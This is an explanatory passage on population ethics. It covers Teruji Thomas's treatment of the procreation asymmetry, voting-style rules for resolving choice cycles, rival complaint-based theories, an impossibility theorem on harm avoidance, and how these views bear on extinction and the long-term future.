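
| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 100 | 105 | 95 |
| Eve | — | 105 | 125 |
| Cain | — | 105 | 125 |

He applies the Harm Minimization View to it. This view is Meacham's theory without the rules for matching people across outcomes. A person's harm is again the gap between their welfare and the highest level available to them, and we choose the option with the least total harm.

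In straight choices between two acts, the results are:

| Available acts | Harm | We ought to choose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Act 1: 5 to Adam. Act 2: none | Act 2 |
| 2 and 3 | Act 2: 20 each to Eve and Cain. Act 3: 10 to Adam | Act 3 |
| 1 and 3 | Act 1: none. Act 3: 5 to Adam | Act 1 |

Whichever act we pick, there is another that we ought to choose over it. Thomas doesn't blame the Harm Minimization View for this cycle, because each judgement behind it is attractive to someone who accepts the procreation asymmetry. Compared with Act 1, Act 2 benefits Adam and gives two more people wonderful lives. Act 3 gives the same three people more welfare than Act 2 does. And if nobody has to create happy people, Adam needn't give up 5 units in Act 3 to create Eve and Cain.

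One could avoid the problem by denying that we must choose Act 2 over Act 1. Thomas mentions a form of utilitarianism that does so by treating every good life as neutral in Broome's greedy sense. This view has no cycles, but it never requires us to create anyone, however much the new person would benefit people who already exist. Parents would not be required to have another child whose bone marrow would save their daughter's life, even if that child would also have an excellent life.

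When all three acts are available, the Harm Minimization View does select one. The totals are 5, 40 and 10, so it requires Act 1. A case of Jacob Ross's shows what is wrong with choosing by these totals:

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 10 | 20 | −200 |
| Eve | — | 20 | 100 |
| Total harm | 10 | 80 | 220 |

Act 2 wins against either alternative when only those two options are available. It is better for Adam than Act 1, and Act 3 would leave him with 220 fewer units to give Eve another 80. But when all three are available, the view requires Act 1, because Eve could have had 100 instead of the 20 she gets in Act 2. We would have to halve Adam's welfare to avoid giving Eve a good life that could have been better. It would be strange for Eve to press her complaint about Act 2, because the only ways to meet it are to give Adam a terrible life or not to create her.

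### Choosing as voters do

Elections can produce cycles too. One majority may prefer candidate A to B, another B to C, and another C to A. Voting theorists have devised many rules for picking a winner in such cases, and Thomas adapts one of them, Markus Schulze's "beatpath" rule. He replaces the size of a majority with the strength of our reasons for choosing one option over another.

The rule uses chains of options in which we ought to choose each option over the one before it. A chain is as strong as its weakest step. If the strongest chain leading from Act 2 to Act 3 is stronger than any chain leading back, then Act 3 beats Act 2. An option is permissible if and only if nothing beats it. In Ross's case, only Act 2 is permissible, since no chain leads away from it. An option that wins every straight choice (a "Condorcet winner" in voting theory) is always the only permissible one.

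For the mere addition case, the strengths depend on whether new happy lives can justify a cost to Adam. On a hard view they can't, and Thomas's formula gives these figures:

| Step | Strength | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| From Act 1 to Act 2 | 5 | Adam gains 5 |
| From Act 2 to Act 3 | 30 | Eve and Cain gain 40, Adam loses 10 |
| From Act 3 to Act 1 | 5 | Adam gains 5 |

Act 3 beats Act 2, because the chain from Act 2 to Act 3 has a strength of 30 and the one leading back through Act 1 has a strength of only 5. Neither Act 1 nor Act 3 beats the other, because the strongest chain in each direction has a strength of 5. We may therefore leave Eve and Cain uncreated or create them at 125, but we may not choose Act 2. If there were also an option with no people at all, it would be permissible alongside Acts 1 and 3. Thomas thinks it would be implausible if the empty option were the only permissible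 one, although it is the only option that would not lose to any of the others in a choice between two.

A soft view changes the last row of the table because it lets the new happy lives justify Adam's loss of 5. If Act 1 and Act 3 are the only options, we may then pick either. This breaks the cycle and leaves a chain from Act 1 through Act 2 to Act 3. With all three acts available, only Act 3 is permissible.

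The result is surprising if we replace Adam with the eight billion people alive now, and Eve and Cain with 10^20 future people, who would be the same individuals in Acts 2 and 3. Under the soft view, we may let humanity end if Acts 1 and 3 are the only options. But if Act 2 is also possible, we must choose Act 3 and accept a small loss to everyone alive. Act 1 is ruled out because existing people would be better off in Act 2, and Act 2 is ruled out because future people would be better off in Act 3. So a theory with no duty to create happy people can still require us to create 10^20 of them because a third option exists. The hard view still permits Act 1 in this case.

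Thomas prefers Schulze's rule partly because simpler rules give wrong results. A rule proposed by Gerard Vong, for example, adds up the reasons for and against each option. Suppose three options form a cycle with equally strong reasons at every step, so that all three are permissible. Now add a fourth option that is the same as one of them except that the agent also twitches her nose. Vong's rule makes one of the original options compulsory, because it beats both the copied option and the new one. Schulze's rule still permits all four.

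### Objections that count and objections that don't

Joe Horton and Abelard Podgorski keep the idea that only complaints can make an act wrong, but they change which complaints matter. Horton's theory is called Avoid Reasonable Objections. A person can reasonably object to an act if she exists, hasn't consented to it, and there was an alternative that meets four conditions:

1. It would have been better for her.
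2. It would have given more total welfare to the people who exist if we do the act, counting zero for anyone it leaves uncreated.
3. It would have contained more total welfare than the act does.
4. Nobody could have reasonably objected to it.

On Horton's view, we should act so that nobody can reasonably object. In Ross's case, Eve can't object to Act 2, because Act 3 would have given her and Adam a total of −100, compared with 40 under Act 2. Adam can object to both of the other acts, so Act 2 is required. Horton adds a clause for objections that depend on one another in a circle.

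Thornley, in *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance*, finds the same kind of problem in another version of the familiar case. We can create Amy with welfare 1, Bobby with welfare 100, or both with welfare 49 each. Bobby can object to our creating both, because the total would have been 100 rather than 98 if we had created him alone. Amy can't object to being created alone, because the only option better for her is creating both, and Bobby can object to that. Horton's theory therefore permits us to create Amy alone with a barely good life but forbids us to create both children with lives forty-nine times as good.

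A tiny difference in the numbers also changes the verdict. If each child would have 50 instead, creating Bobby alone no longer gives a higher total, so his objection fails. Creating both becomes permissible, and creating Amy alone becomes wrong. Thomas's method forbids creating Amy alone in either version. On a hard view, it requires us to create Bobby alone in both versions, which was the easiest result to accept on a narrow view in the earlier case. On a soft view, it also permits creating both children when each would have 50, because Amy's good life then makes up for Bobby's loss.

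Podgorski treats a decision as a tournament. He compares options two at a time and adds up the complaints against each. People who would exist under only one of the two options have no complaint about it if their lives are good, and their welfare helps answer the complaints of others. An option defeats another if it faces a smaller total of unanswered complaints. It covers the other if it also defeats every option the other defeats. An option is permissible if no other option covers it.

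This too gives the right result in Ross's case, where Act 2 covers both rivals. Thornley's counterexample has these options:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | 100 | 0 | — |
| Bobby | — | 2 | 1 |

If only Options 1 and 2 are available, Amy has a complaint of 100 against Option 2, and Bobby's life offsets only 2 units of it. Option 1 defeats and covers Option 2, so we must choose Option 1. If we add Option 3, Option 2 defeats it because Bobby is 1 unit better off in Option 2. Option 1 doesn't defeat Option 3, since nobody exists in both and all the lives are good. Option 1 therefore no longer covers Option 2. We may now choose Option 2, which gives Amy a life that isn't good instead of a wonderful one, merely because we could also have created Bobby with a slightly worse life.

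Podgorski's tournament records which option wins each comparison but ignores the margin. This is a problem because it permits Option 2 because of a comparison involving 1 unit for Bobby, even though Amy has an unanswered complaint of 98. Schulze's rule takes the margins into account and forbids Option 2. But it also forbids creating Bobby alone, although we were free to do that when the only alternative was Amy at 100.

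### An impossibility theorem

One might hope that a better theory of complaints would avoid all these results. Campbell and Kaczmarek (2026), in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, argue that none can. They define a harm-avoidance theory as one on which an option that harms nobody is permissible. A person suffers harm if they are worse off than they could have been, or if they have a bad life and needn't have existed. (To set the non-identity problem aside, they use cases where nobody takes another possible person's place.) Campbell and Kaczmarek prove that such a theory must violate at least one of four principles:

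- **No dilemmas.** At least one option is permissible.
- **No sadism.** If one option gives everyone in it a bad life, it is wrong to choose it when another would give those people and some additional people equally good lives.
- **No backfiring.** Suppose an option harms at most one person, and a rival is even worse for her. If we aren't required to choose the rival in a straight choice between them, adding more options doesn't make it required.
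- **A limit on harm.** A permissible option can't harm arbitrarily more people than every alternative does, and harm each of them by arbitrarily more.

The proof uses options like these, where Ella exists whatever we do:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ella | −9 | 1 | −10 |
| Many other people | — | 1 | 1,000 |

In a choice between only Options 1 and 3, Option 1 harms nobody, so it is permissible and Option 3 isn't required. Option 3 is even worse for Ella, so by the principle against backfiring it isn't required when we add Option 2 either. If there are no dilemmas, Option 1 or Option 2 must then be permissible. The principle against sadism rules out Option 1, which leaves Ella in misery when everybody could have had a good life. But Option 2 makes each of the other people 999 units worse off, and if there are enough of them, and their lives under Option 3 are good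 enough, this harm exceeds any limit we might set. So neither option is permissible, which is a contradiction.

Horton's theory goes wrong even if there is only one other person, Fred. Nobody can reasonably object to Option 3, because it has by far the highest total. Fred can therefore object to Option 2, so Ella's complaint about Option 1 fails and we may leave her at −9. Michael McDermott's revised theory, under which an objection counts only if the better alternative involves less total harm, has the same result.

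Campbell and Kaczmarek don't offer a theory of their own, but they think the least bad response is to give up the limit on harm, perhaps by giving people who exist anyway absolute priority over others who would have good lives. In one mere addition case, Josie would have 100 if we created no one else, 101 if we also created someone at 1, or 99 if we created that person at 99. Absolute priority would require us to give Josie 101, even though the new person would then have 1 rather than 99. That is hard to accept, and it becomes harder as the number of new people grows.

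Thomas's rule violates the principle against backfiring. With Ella and Fred, it requires Option 3, even though on a hard view we ought to choose Option 1 when Option 2 isn't available. This sounds bizarre but can be defended. The reason against Option 3 concerns 1 unit for Ella, while much stronger reasons favour Option 2 over Option 1 and Option 3 over Option 2. If we have to disregard one of these reasons, it makes sense to disregard the weakest. And someone who already accepts that new options can change which of the old ones are permissible has little reason to insist on the principle against backfiring.

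The defence is less successful if we change Ella's level under Option 3 from −10 to −100. On a hard view, the strengths become:

| Step | Strength |
|---|---|
| From Option 1 to Option 2 | 10 |
| From Option 2 to Option 3 | 898 |
| From Option 3 to Option 1 | 91 |

The weakest step is now from Option 1 to Option 2. Thomas's rule then requires Option 1, so we must leave Ella at −9 when we could have given her and Fred good lives. A soft view avoids this because Fred's happy life can justify Ella's loss, but then we must choose Option 3 and put Ella at −100. Both verdicts are hard to believe. Schulze's rule takes no account of why a step is weak. Here the weak step rescues Ella from a bad life, while the strong one gives more happiness to someone who would be doing well anyway and leaves Ella in torment. Giving more weight to the worst off would help, but by the theorem, some version of the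 case will remain a problem.

Campbell and Kaczmarek think their result threatens the procreation asymmetry itself. If we aren't required to create happy people, it is hard to see how we could be required to make Ella more miserable to create them. Any theory without such a requirement will conflict with the same four principles, whether or not it mentions harm.

### Do cycles refute these views?

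If "better than" is transitive, any theory of value that implies a cycle is false. Broome regards its transitivity as a truth of logic, and Thomas agrees, though Larry Temkin is among the few philosophers who deny it. Because Thomas accepts transitivity, he says that his verdicts about Adam, Eve and Cain concern what we ought to choose, not which outcome is better.

When we compare Act 1 with Act 3, Eve and Cain exist under only one of the options, so their happiness gives us no duty to create them. When we compare Act 2 with Act 3, they exist either way, and we owe them the better life. Since different considerations matter in different comparisons, we have no reason to expect the verdicts to form a single ranking. Similarly, in an election, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even if each voter's ranking is consistent.

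Cycles still cause a practical problem. Suppose we start with Act 1 and someone offers us exchanges, first for Act 2, then for Act 3, and finally for a version of Act 1 in which Adam has 99 instead of 100. We ought to accept each exchange considered by itself, but we end up making Adam worse off for nothing. If all four options are available together, Schulze's rule forbids the inferior version of Act 1. Thomas doesn't address choices made in sequence. Someone who knew which exchanges were coming could avoid the loss by stopping at Act 2, since going further would leave Adam at 99. But Act 2 is forbidden when all the options are available together, so what we may bring about depends on the order in which we are offered the options. Wide views had the same problem with Thornley's levers.

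Someone who finds this tolerable can accept the cycle and keep the asymmetry. The theorem about Ella is a more serious threat to the asymmetry, because its principles are stated in terms of permissibility and don't require "ought to choose" to be transitive.

Limiting the claim to what we ought to do also leaves it unable to show that a forgone future is no loss, because that conclusion needs the claim about value. Thomas's soft views always permit whatever maximises expected total welfare, so they fit easily with his suggestion that total welfare measures how good an outcome is.

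## A future of mostly good lives and some bad ones

In Thomas's mere addition case, Eve and Cain have excellent lives whenever they exist, but a real population would include some bad lives. Even if only one person in a billion had a bad life, a future of 10^20 people would contain a hundred billion bad lives. The procreation asymmetry leaves open what to do when we can't create the good lives without some bad ones.

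In a 2019 talk about his paper, Thomas reduced the problem to a small model. Adam stands for the people alive now, and the others for possible future people:

| | Act 1 | Act 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 10 | 10 |
| Eve | — | 10 |
| Cain | — | 10 |
| Abel | — | −1 |

### One complaint against the whole future

If we choose Act 2, Abel has a complaint, because his life is bad and he needn't have existed. Nobody has a complaint about Act 1, since Adam is at 10 either way and the other three never exist. So if only complaints matter, we ought to choose Act 1. That would be true even if Eve and Cain were at 10,000, or if there were a billion more people like them.

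The Harm Minimization View gives the same result, because Act 2 does 1 unit of harm and Act 1 does none. On a large scale, it favours extinction very strongly. In the earlier example of a forgone future, one person in a hundred was at −20, which comes to 2 × 10^19 units of harm, far more than the 8 × 10^10 units that existing people stood to gain. Benatar also thinks extinction would be better, but his argument starts from the pain within good lives, whereas this one works even if Eve and Cain never feel any pain.

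Few philosophers would accept this conclusion. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, writes that surely only a few theorists hold that human extinction would be good and survival bad. Meacham saw that his own theory had this problem and suggested that considerations outside the theory might overturn the verdict. Thomas agrees that such considerations may exist but doubts that they are strong enough. They would have to outweigh the harm of potentially trillions of bad lives, and the good lives would not offset any of that harm.

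### Reasons that justify without requiring

Thomas's solution uses the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between requiring and justifying reasons. A requiring reason for an act can make it wrong not to do the act, while a justifying reason can only make the act permissible when there are requiring reasons against it. Pummer illustrates the difference with a boulder that is about to crush a stranger. You can stop it only by putting your legs in its path, and you would lose them. Losing your legs justifies not saving the stranger, but it doesn't require you to hold back, so you would do nothing wrong by making the sacrifice.

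Thomas treats good lives in a similar way. Abel's life gives us a requiring reason of strength 1 against Act 2. Eve's and Cain's lives together give us a justifying reason of strength 20 in its favour. This cancels the reason against Act 2, and the remaining 19 units have no effect, so we may choose either act. If Abel's life were at −25, the good lives would cancel only 20 of the 25 units against Act 2. The other 5 would remain, so we ought to choose Act 1.

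Thomas calls this offsetting, and the general principle the Group-Level Asymmetry. Under this principle, if we can create either nobody or some new people, with no effect on anyone else, we ought not to create them if their lives would be bad on average. If their lives would be good on average, we may create them but don't have to.

McMahan (2013), in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, suggests how Eve's life can count in favour of creating her even if existing isn't better for her than never existing. He argues that causing someone to exist can be good for that person without being better for them, because "better" would imply that never existing would have been worse. Elsewhere in the article, according to Thomas, McMahan distinguishes a good's weight as a reason from its weight in cancelling something bad. But McMahan thinks that good lives have both kinds of weight,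 so he doesn't accept that they can only justify.

A more serious worry is that Eve's happiness does nothing for Abel, who has a bad life. When Pummer lets Amy's happy years justify her six months of suffering, the happiness and the suffering belong to the same person. Saying that Amy's life was worth its pain to her is different from saying that Abel's misery was acceptable because other people were happy. Thomas himself notes that McMahan applies his distinction most clearly within a single life.

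The offsetting view justifies bad lives only when we can't create the good lives without them, so it is less callous than it may sound. Suppose we could also create Eve and Cain without Abel. Eve and Cain would then exist with or without him, so the only difference between the two options would be Abel's bad life, and adding him would be wrong.

There are also theories of wellbeing on which good lives cannot justify bad ones. The online essay *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* points to views on which happiness is the absence of cravings and other disturbances. On these views, no life is positive in itself, so Eve and Cain would be at zero at best and could not offset even Abel's single unit. Fehige's antifrustrationism has the same implication.

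*Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, which contains the theorem about Ella, also considers whether a reason that can only justify might indirectly produce a requirement. Georgia will have a welfare of 100 if we create nobody. We could raise her to 101 by creating Hank at −1,000, or leave her at 100 and create Irving at 1,000. Creating nobody and creating Irving each leave Georgia 1 unit worse off than she could have been, so there is a requiring reason against each. One might think that Irving's good life cancels the reason against creating him, while the reason against creating nobody remains. We would then have to create Irving, although the only difference from creating nobody is that he exists.

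Thomas's theory avoids this. It compares options two at a time. Creating Hank loses to both other options, and neither of those has an advantage over the other, so we may create Irving or nobody. His soft views sometimes require us to create happy people when there are three options, as in the mere addition case, but never when the only alternative is to create nobody.

### A coin that lands on its edge

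The same problem arises with a single child if we don't know how its life will go. Suppose that Eve's welfare depends on the toss of a coin, which has a tiny chance of landing on its edge:

| | Heads | Tails | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't create Eve | — | — | — |
| Create Eve | 100 | 100 | −1 |

If the chance of the edge is one in a million, creating Eve involves an expected harm of one millionth of a unit, while not creating her involves none. A rule to minimise expected harm therefore forbids us to create her, even though her expected welfare is almost 100. Any child might have a bad life, so this rule would make all procreation wrong, other things equal.

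McDermott, who first proposed minimising harm, suggested comparing what happens to Eve in each case with what she could have expected under the alternative. That doesn't help here, because a life at −1 is still worse than never existing, which counts as zero.

Meacham appears to have had a better idea, which is to compare Eve's expected welfare under each option. Creating her then does her no harm. But we have to decide how to count the cases in which she doesn't exist. If we count her welfare in them as zero, failing to create her harms her by almost 100 units, and we are close to the total view. We could exempt people who are certain never to exist, but then an act that left Eve a minute chance of existing would harm her greatly, while an act that left her no chance would not harm her.

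Or we could ignore the cases in which Eve doesn't exist and compare how well her life would go if she did. But suppose one act would certainly create her at −10, and another would create her at −11 only if the coin landed on its edge. This method would favour certain misery over a tiny risk of slightly worse misery.

Thomas concludes that a plausible theory should satisfy what he calls the Expectational Asymmetry. It applies to the same choices as the Group-Level Asymmetry but uses each new person's expected welfare instead of the group's average. Creating the new people is wrong if every one of them has negative expected welfare, and optional if every one of them has positive expected welfare.

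This permits us to create Eve. In its simple form, it would also permit us to create somebody with an even chance of a life at 100 or at −99, since the expected welfare is 0.5. Few parents would think that acceptable. Thomas allows that we may want a version more cautious about risks to the child, but he keeps to the simple form to separate the question of creating people from the question of how to treat risk.

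### Three principles that connect risks and groups

The coin case is about one person who might have a bad life, while Abel's is about a group in which one person certainly will. Thomas argues that we must treat the two kinds of case alike. His argument rests on three principles, each describing a change that shouldn't affect which options in a choice are permissible. The principles concern each person's pair of results, such as a life at 10 under one option and no life under the other.

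1. Personwise Supervenience: it makes no difference which outcome of the coin toss gives a person which pair of results, as long as the probability of each pair stays the same for that person.
2. Statewise Supervenience: it makes no difference who gets which pair of results, as long as the same number of people get each pair in each outcome.
3. Scale Invariance: it makes no difference if we replace each person with the same number of people who have exactly that person's interests.

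To see how they work together, leave out Adam, whom the choice doesn't affect, and imagine a lottery with three equally likely outcomes. We can create nobody, or we can create Ann, Bea and Cat with these levels:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 10 | −1 |
| Bea | 10 | −1 | 10 |
| Cat | −1 | 10 | 10 |

Whatever the outcome, two people are at 10 and one is at −1, just as with Eve, Cain and Abel. By the statewise principle, we have to treat this choice like theirs. But each of the three has a two-thirds chance of a life at 10 and a one-third chance of one at −1. The personwise principle lets us rearrange the rows so that all three are at 10 in the first two outcomes and at −1 in the third. They now have identical interests, so Scale Invariance lets us replace them with one person.

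So we must treat the choice whether to create Eve, Cain and Abel like the choice whether to create one person with a two-thirds chance of welfare 10 and a one-third chance of welfare −1. That person's expected welfare equals the group's average welfare, 19 ÷ 3, or about 6.3. In general, the three principles make the Expectational Asymmetry and the Group-Level Asymmetry equivalent. Anyone who thinks we may create a child with a small risk of a bad life must then accept that good lives can offset bad ones across people.

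This directly answers the worry about Abel. A critic could reply that Ann had a good chance of a happy life, while Abel never had any. However, we normally don't know which future people will have bad lives. Three future children may each have a one-third chance of the bad life if we identify them by birth order, but if we identify them as "the two happy ones" and "the unhappy one", the last is certain to have it. Someone who rejects the statewise principle has to say which of these descriptions of the same choice is the right one to use, and Thomas, drawing on work by Anna Mahtani, thinks there is no easy way to do that.

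The principles rule out some familiar views. An egalitarian may care whether people's good and bad luck coincide, but the personwise principle gives this no weight. Others think that additional people matter less as a population grows, which conflicts with Scale Invariance. Thomas sets these views aside because they have little to do with the asymmetry.

Thomas's three principles also connect the non-identity problem with risk. Suppose that one act would create Eve at level 1 if a coin lands heads, and another would create her at level 10 if it lands tails. If we knew how the coin would land, we would know that one act would create Eve with a happy life and the other would create nobody, and we would be free to choose either. Under the principles, we must treat this choice like one between creating one person at level 1 and a different person at level 10. Wide views therefore require the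 second act, while narrow views permit either, even though it may seem that we ought to choose the second for Eve's sake.

Thomas's main result, the Supervenience Theorem, is more general. If the three principles hold, then once we know what a theory implies about choices without risk, we can work out what it implies about every choice with risk. It is also enough to know what the theory implies about choices in which only one person might exist. (The proof covers choices with finitely many possible outcomes whose probabilities are fractions, which is hardly a limitation in practice.) For example:

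| If we do this without risk | Then we must do this with risk |
|---|---|
| Maximise total welfare | Maximise expected total welfare |
| Maximise average welfare | Maximise expected total welfare divided by the expected number of people |
| Minimise total harm | Minimise expected total harm |

The last row explains why the Harm Minimization View was wrong twice. If it forbids Act 2 because of Abel, it must also forbid creating Eve because the coin might land on its edge. The middle row is a little surprising because its quantity is not the expected average, and ordinary expected utility theory would not recommend maximising it.

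The theorem is compatible with the total view, with a weak asymmetry and with theories that give more weight to the worst off, so it does not favour the asymmetry. But it makes the remaining task much smaller, because we only need to state a plausible theory for choices without risk.

### The wide, hard view as a formula

Thomas describes four such theories, one for each combination of narrow or wide with hard or soft. In his talk he focused on the wide, hard view, which he thought was probably the most popular. It is wide because we generally have to create happier people in place of less happy ones, and hard because new good lives can't justify making people who exist anyway worse off.

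Take two options, and call the one with at least as many people the larger. The strength of our reasons for choosing it is the sum of three terms:

- the change in the total welfare of necessary people;
- the change in total welfare for an equal number of contingent people;
- the total welfare of the excess people, if it is negative.

To work out the last two terms, we find the average welfare of the contingent people in each option. If the larger option has M contingent people with average welfare V, and the smaller has N with average welfare W, the formula is

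strength = (change for necessary people) + N × (V − W) + (M − N) × V if V is negative.

We ought to choose the larger option if the sum is positive and the smaller one if it is negative. If it is zero, we may choose either.

For Adam, Eve, Cain and Abel, the result is zero. Adam is unaffected, and there are no contingent people in Act 1 to compare with those in Act 2, so all three new people are excess people. Their total is 19, which is positive, so it doesn't count. If Abel were at −25, their total would be −5, and our reasons for Act 2 would have a strength of −5. We ought then to choose Act 1, even if Act 2 also gave Adam another 3 units, since −5 + 3 is still below zero.

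All three terms can matter when both options contain contingent people:

| | Smaller option | Larger option |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 10 | 9 |
| Two people | 4 and 4 | — |
| Three different people | — | 8, 8 and −1 |

The three people in the larger option have an average welfare of 5, so the calculation is:

| Part | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 9 − 10 | −1 |
| Two contingent people in each option | 2 × (5 − 4) | +2 |
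| One excess person | 5, but positive | 0 |
| Total | | +1 |

We ought to choose the larger option, even though Adam loses a unit and somebody has a bad life. On the total view, its advantage would be 6 rather than 1, because the excess person's 5 units would also count. But if the two people in the smaller option were at 5 instead of 4, the middle row would be zero and we ought to choose the smaller option for Adam's sake, even if the larger option contained a trillion more people at an average of 5.

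The theorem implies that the formula barely changes when there is risk. The formula then uses expected totals and expected numbers, so the average becomes the expected total welfare of contingent people divided by their expected number.

### May existing people bear the cost?

The division between hard and soft views appears most clearly when there are no bad lives:

| | Act 1 | Act 2 |
|---|---|---|
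| Adam | 10 | 9 |
| Eve | — | 9 |
| Cain | — | 9 |

On a hard view, we ought to choose Act 1, because Act 2 leaves Adam 1 unit worse off and Eve's and Cain's lives can't make up for that. On a soft view, their 18 units offset his loss, so we may choose either act.

Many philosophers prefer the hard verdict. It forbids us to reduce very happy people to lives that are barely good in order to add many more people, as in the repugnant conclusion. Melinda Roberts gives another example, in which we can either feed a starving child or create a happy one. We ought to feed the starving child, but a soft view might leave us free not to. Thomas finds this somewhat persuasive, but suspects the example may depend on something other than welfare, such as the power we seem to have over the starving child.

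He gives two arguments for the soft view. If Eve's and Cain's good lives can justify creating Abel, whose whole life is bad, it is puzzling why they can't also justify a small loss to Adam, who would have 9 instead of 10. A defender of the hard view could say that Adam already has a claim on us, since he exists whatever we do. But if we choose Act 2 in the earlier case, Abel has a claim on us too, and his complaint is that we gave him a life not worth living.

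Thomas's other argument uses the three principles. Suppose there are three equally likely outcomes, and we can choose between these prospects for Eve:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect 1 | 10 | — | — |
| Prospect 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Either choice seems permissible, as Roberts believes. But Eve has a one-third chance of being in Adam's position, with 10 under Prospect 1 and 9 under the other option, and a two-thirds chance of being in Eve's or Cain's position, with no life under Prospect 1 and 9 under the other option. The three principles require us to treat this choice like the one about Adam. The hard view therefore requires us to choose Prospect 1 for its one-third chance of giving Eve one more unit, even though she will then probably never exist.

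Thomas doesn't think these arguments settle the matter, and the soft view has a serious problem of its own. On a soft view, a one-in-a-billion chance of the Good Future is more than enough to offset the loss of all the wellbeing of the eight billion people alive. The total view would require us to sacrifice them for this chance, while the soft view would permit it, as far as beneficence goes. Only something outside the theory, such as their rights, could forbid it.

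We could try to limit the sacrifice by giving good lives only half their weight when they offset a loss or a bad life. But then Eve's and Cain's 20 units could offset only 10, and we would be forbidden to create them with an Abel at −15, although the average life in the group would be good. Thomas points out that such a view violates both of his asymmetry principles. We could apply the discount only when good lives offset Adam's losses, but then we would again have to explain why his loss should be harder to justify than Abel's misery.

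### The sign of the total

If a choice has no effect on people who exist anyway, good lives count in full until they balance the bad ones, and after that they count for nothing. Whether we may bring about a future in place of extinction therefore depends on whether its expected total welfare is above or below zero. At the scale of 10^20 people, this makes a dramatic difference. Suppose that good lives are at 50 and bad lives at −20, as before, and that we vary the proportion of bad ones:

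| People with bad lives | Total welfare | Strength for creating this future | On the total view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.93 × 10^21 | 0 | 4.93 × 10^21 |
| 71% | 3 × 10^19 | 0 | 3 × 10^19 |
| 72% | −4 × 10^19 | −4 × 10^19 | −4 × 10^19 |

The first two futures differ enormously, but we have no duty to create either. In the third, one more person in every hundred has a bad life than in the second. That change takes us from having no reason either way to having a reason against creating the third future that is 500 million times as strong as the reason given by the 8 × 10^10 units that existing people had at stake.

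It is easier than it looks to defend giving no credit for going further above zero. A justification answers an objection, and once the objection is answered, more justification adds nothing. If losing your legs would justify not saving a stranger, losing your arms as well would not give you a duty not to save them. Someone who thinks good lives can only answer the objection to creating bad ones should expect any surplus of good to have no further effect.

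It is hard to believe that good lives can justify creating bad ones but can't give us a duty to create anyone. Thornley observes that future lives could contain everything that makes our own lives valuable, including joy, knowledge, achievement and loving relationships. On Thomas's view, those things are important enough to make it permissible to create 10^18 miserable people, yet they would give us no duty to create anyone if nobody had to be miserable. A critic of the asymmetry will say that anything that can justify so much misery must be worth pursuing for its own sake. Thomas can partly agree, since on his suggestion about value the surplus would make the future better without obliging us to create it.

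Many people will object that we plainly ought not to create a future in which 71% of people have bad lives, though the total view would require us to. Thomas's three principles allow them to give bad lives more weight. If each unit of misery counted twice, the good lives would no longer outweigh the bad ones once about 56% of people had bad lives. Someone who thought that even 1% was too many would have to multiply the weight of misery by almost 250 in this example, and would find it hard to avoid ending up close to the strict complaint view.

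In practice, we may also not know whether the future will be good or bad overall. Kruus argues in *Axiological Cluelessness* that we appear to be seriously or even completely ignorant of the long-term future's net value. Suppose its total welfare will be either 10^21 or −10^21. If we think the good outcome has a probability of 51%, the expected total is 2 × 10^19, and on Thomas's view we are free to bring this future about. At 49%, the expected total is −2 × 10^19, and the reason against doing so far outweighs anything at stake for people alive now. Nobody could estimate the probability that precisely. The total view also depends on whether the expected total is positive or negative, but on that view mistakes in both directions matter. On Thomas's view, if we wrongly conclude that the future will be bad, we give up something we had no duty to create.

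Offsetting also makes what we may do depend on how we divide up our choices. We may create Eve, Cain and Abel together. But if we have already created Eve and Cain, and then decide separately about Abel, we may not create him, because creating him would no longer bring about the other two's happiness. Wide views had similar trouble with Thornley's levers. There is some reason for the difference here, since by the time we decide about Abel we can have the good lives without the bad one. Still, a generation that creates only the next one has to rely on the expected welfare of the people whose existence depends on its choice, and can't appeal to the happiness of people who will exist anyway.

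### Preventing extinction or improving the future

Thomas ends his paper by applying the four theories to a simplified choice about the long run. He compares a great future, in which 10^20 people have lives well worth living, with an extinct future and a drab one. The drab future has as many people as the great one, but their lives are on average barely worth living, and some are bad. If we do nothing, the great future is very likely, and each of the others has the same low probability. We have three options:

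- Option A: leave things as they are.
- Option B: replace the chance of extinction with a chance of the great future, at some cost to people alive now.
- Option C: replace the chance of the drab future with a chance of the great future, at the same cost.

He assumes that B and C have the same expected total welfare, that both are better than A on the total view, and that the people in the drab future would be entirely different from those who would replace them. He also assumes that the expected misery of the bad lives in the drab future is greater than the cost to present people. This is easy to satisfy. If the drab future has a probability of one in a million, and 1% of its people are at −20, the expected misery is

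10^−6 × 10^18 × 20 = 2 × 10^13 units.

That is 2,500 times as much as it would cost to take one unit of welfare from each of the eight billion people alive.

With all three options available, Thomas's theories and his voting rule for cycles give these results:

| Theory | Permissible options |
|---|---|
| Narrow, soft | B and C |
| Narrow, hard | C |
| Wide, soft | B and C |
| Wide, hard | C |

None of the theories requires us to reduce the risk of extinction, and Thomas thinks it would be difficult to adjust the case so that any of them did. The hard views forbid it here, because B makes existing people worse off for the sake of additional good lives. On the soft views, those lives justify choosing B but don't require it. These conclusions concern only the people who would never be born. If extinction meant killing the eight billion people alive, their deaths would be a powerful reason to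 prevent it on all these views.

Thomas finds it more surprising that doing nothing is wrong on all four theories. On the wide views, we have to replace drab lives with great ones because the number of people stays the same. On the narrow views, that improvement doesn't matter in itself, but the bad lives in the drab future do, and preventing them justifies a sacrifice by people alive now. The sacrifice is required even on the narrow, soft view, which seems the most permissive of the four.

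This result depends on which good lives can offset bad ones. On Thomas's narrow views, only the difference between the good lives in the two options can offset bad lives. He could instead have let the good lives in each option offset the bad lives in the same option. The good lives in the drab future would then offset its bad ones, and the narrow, hard view would require us to do nothing. He tentatively rejects this alternative because it permits both options when we can create either Eve at 5 and Cain at −1, or Abel at 5. Thomas thinks we ought to create Abel, because that would produce just as much happiness without Cain's misery.

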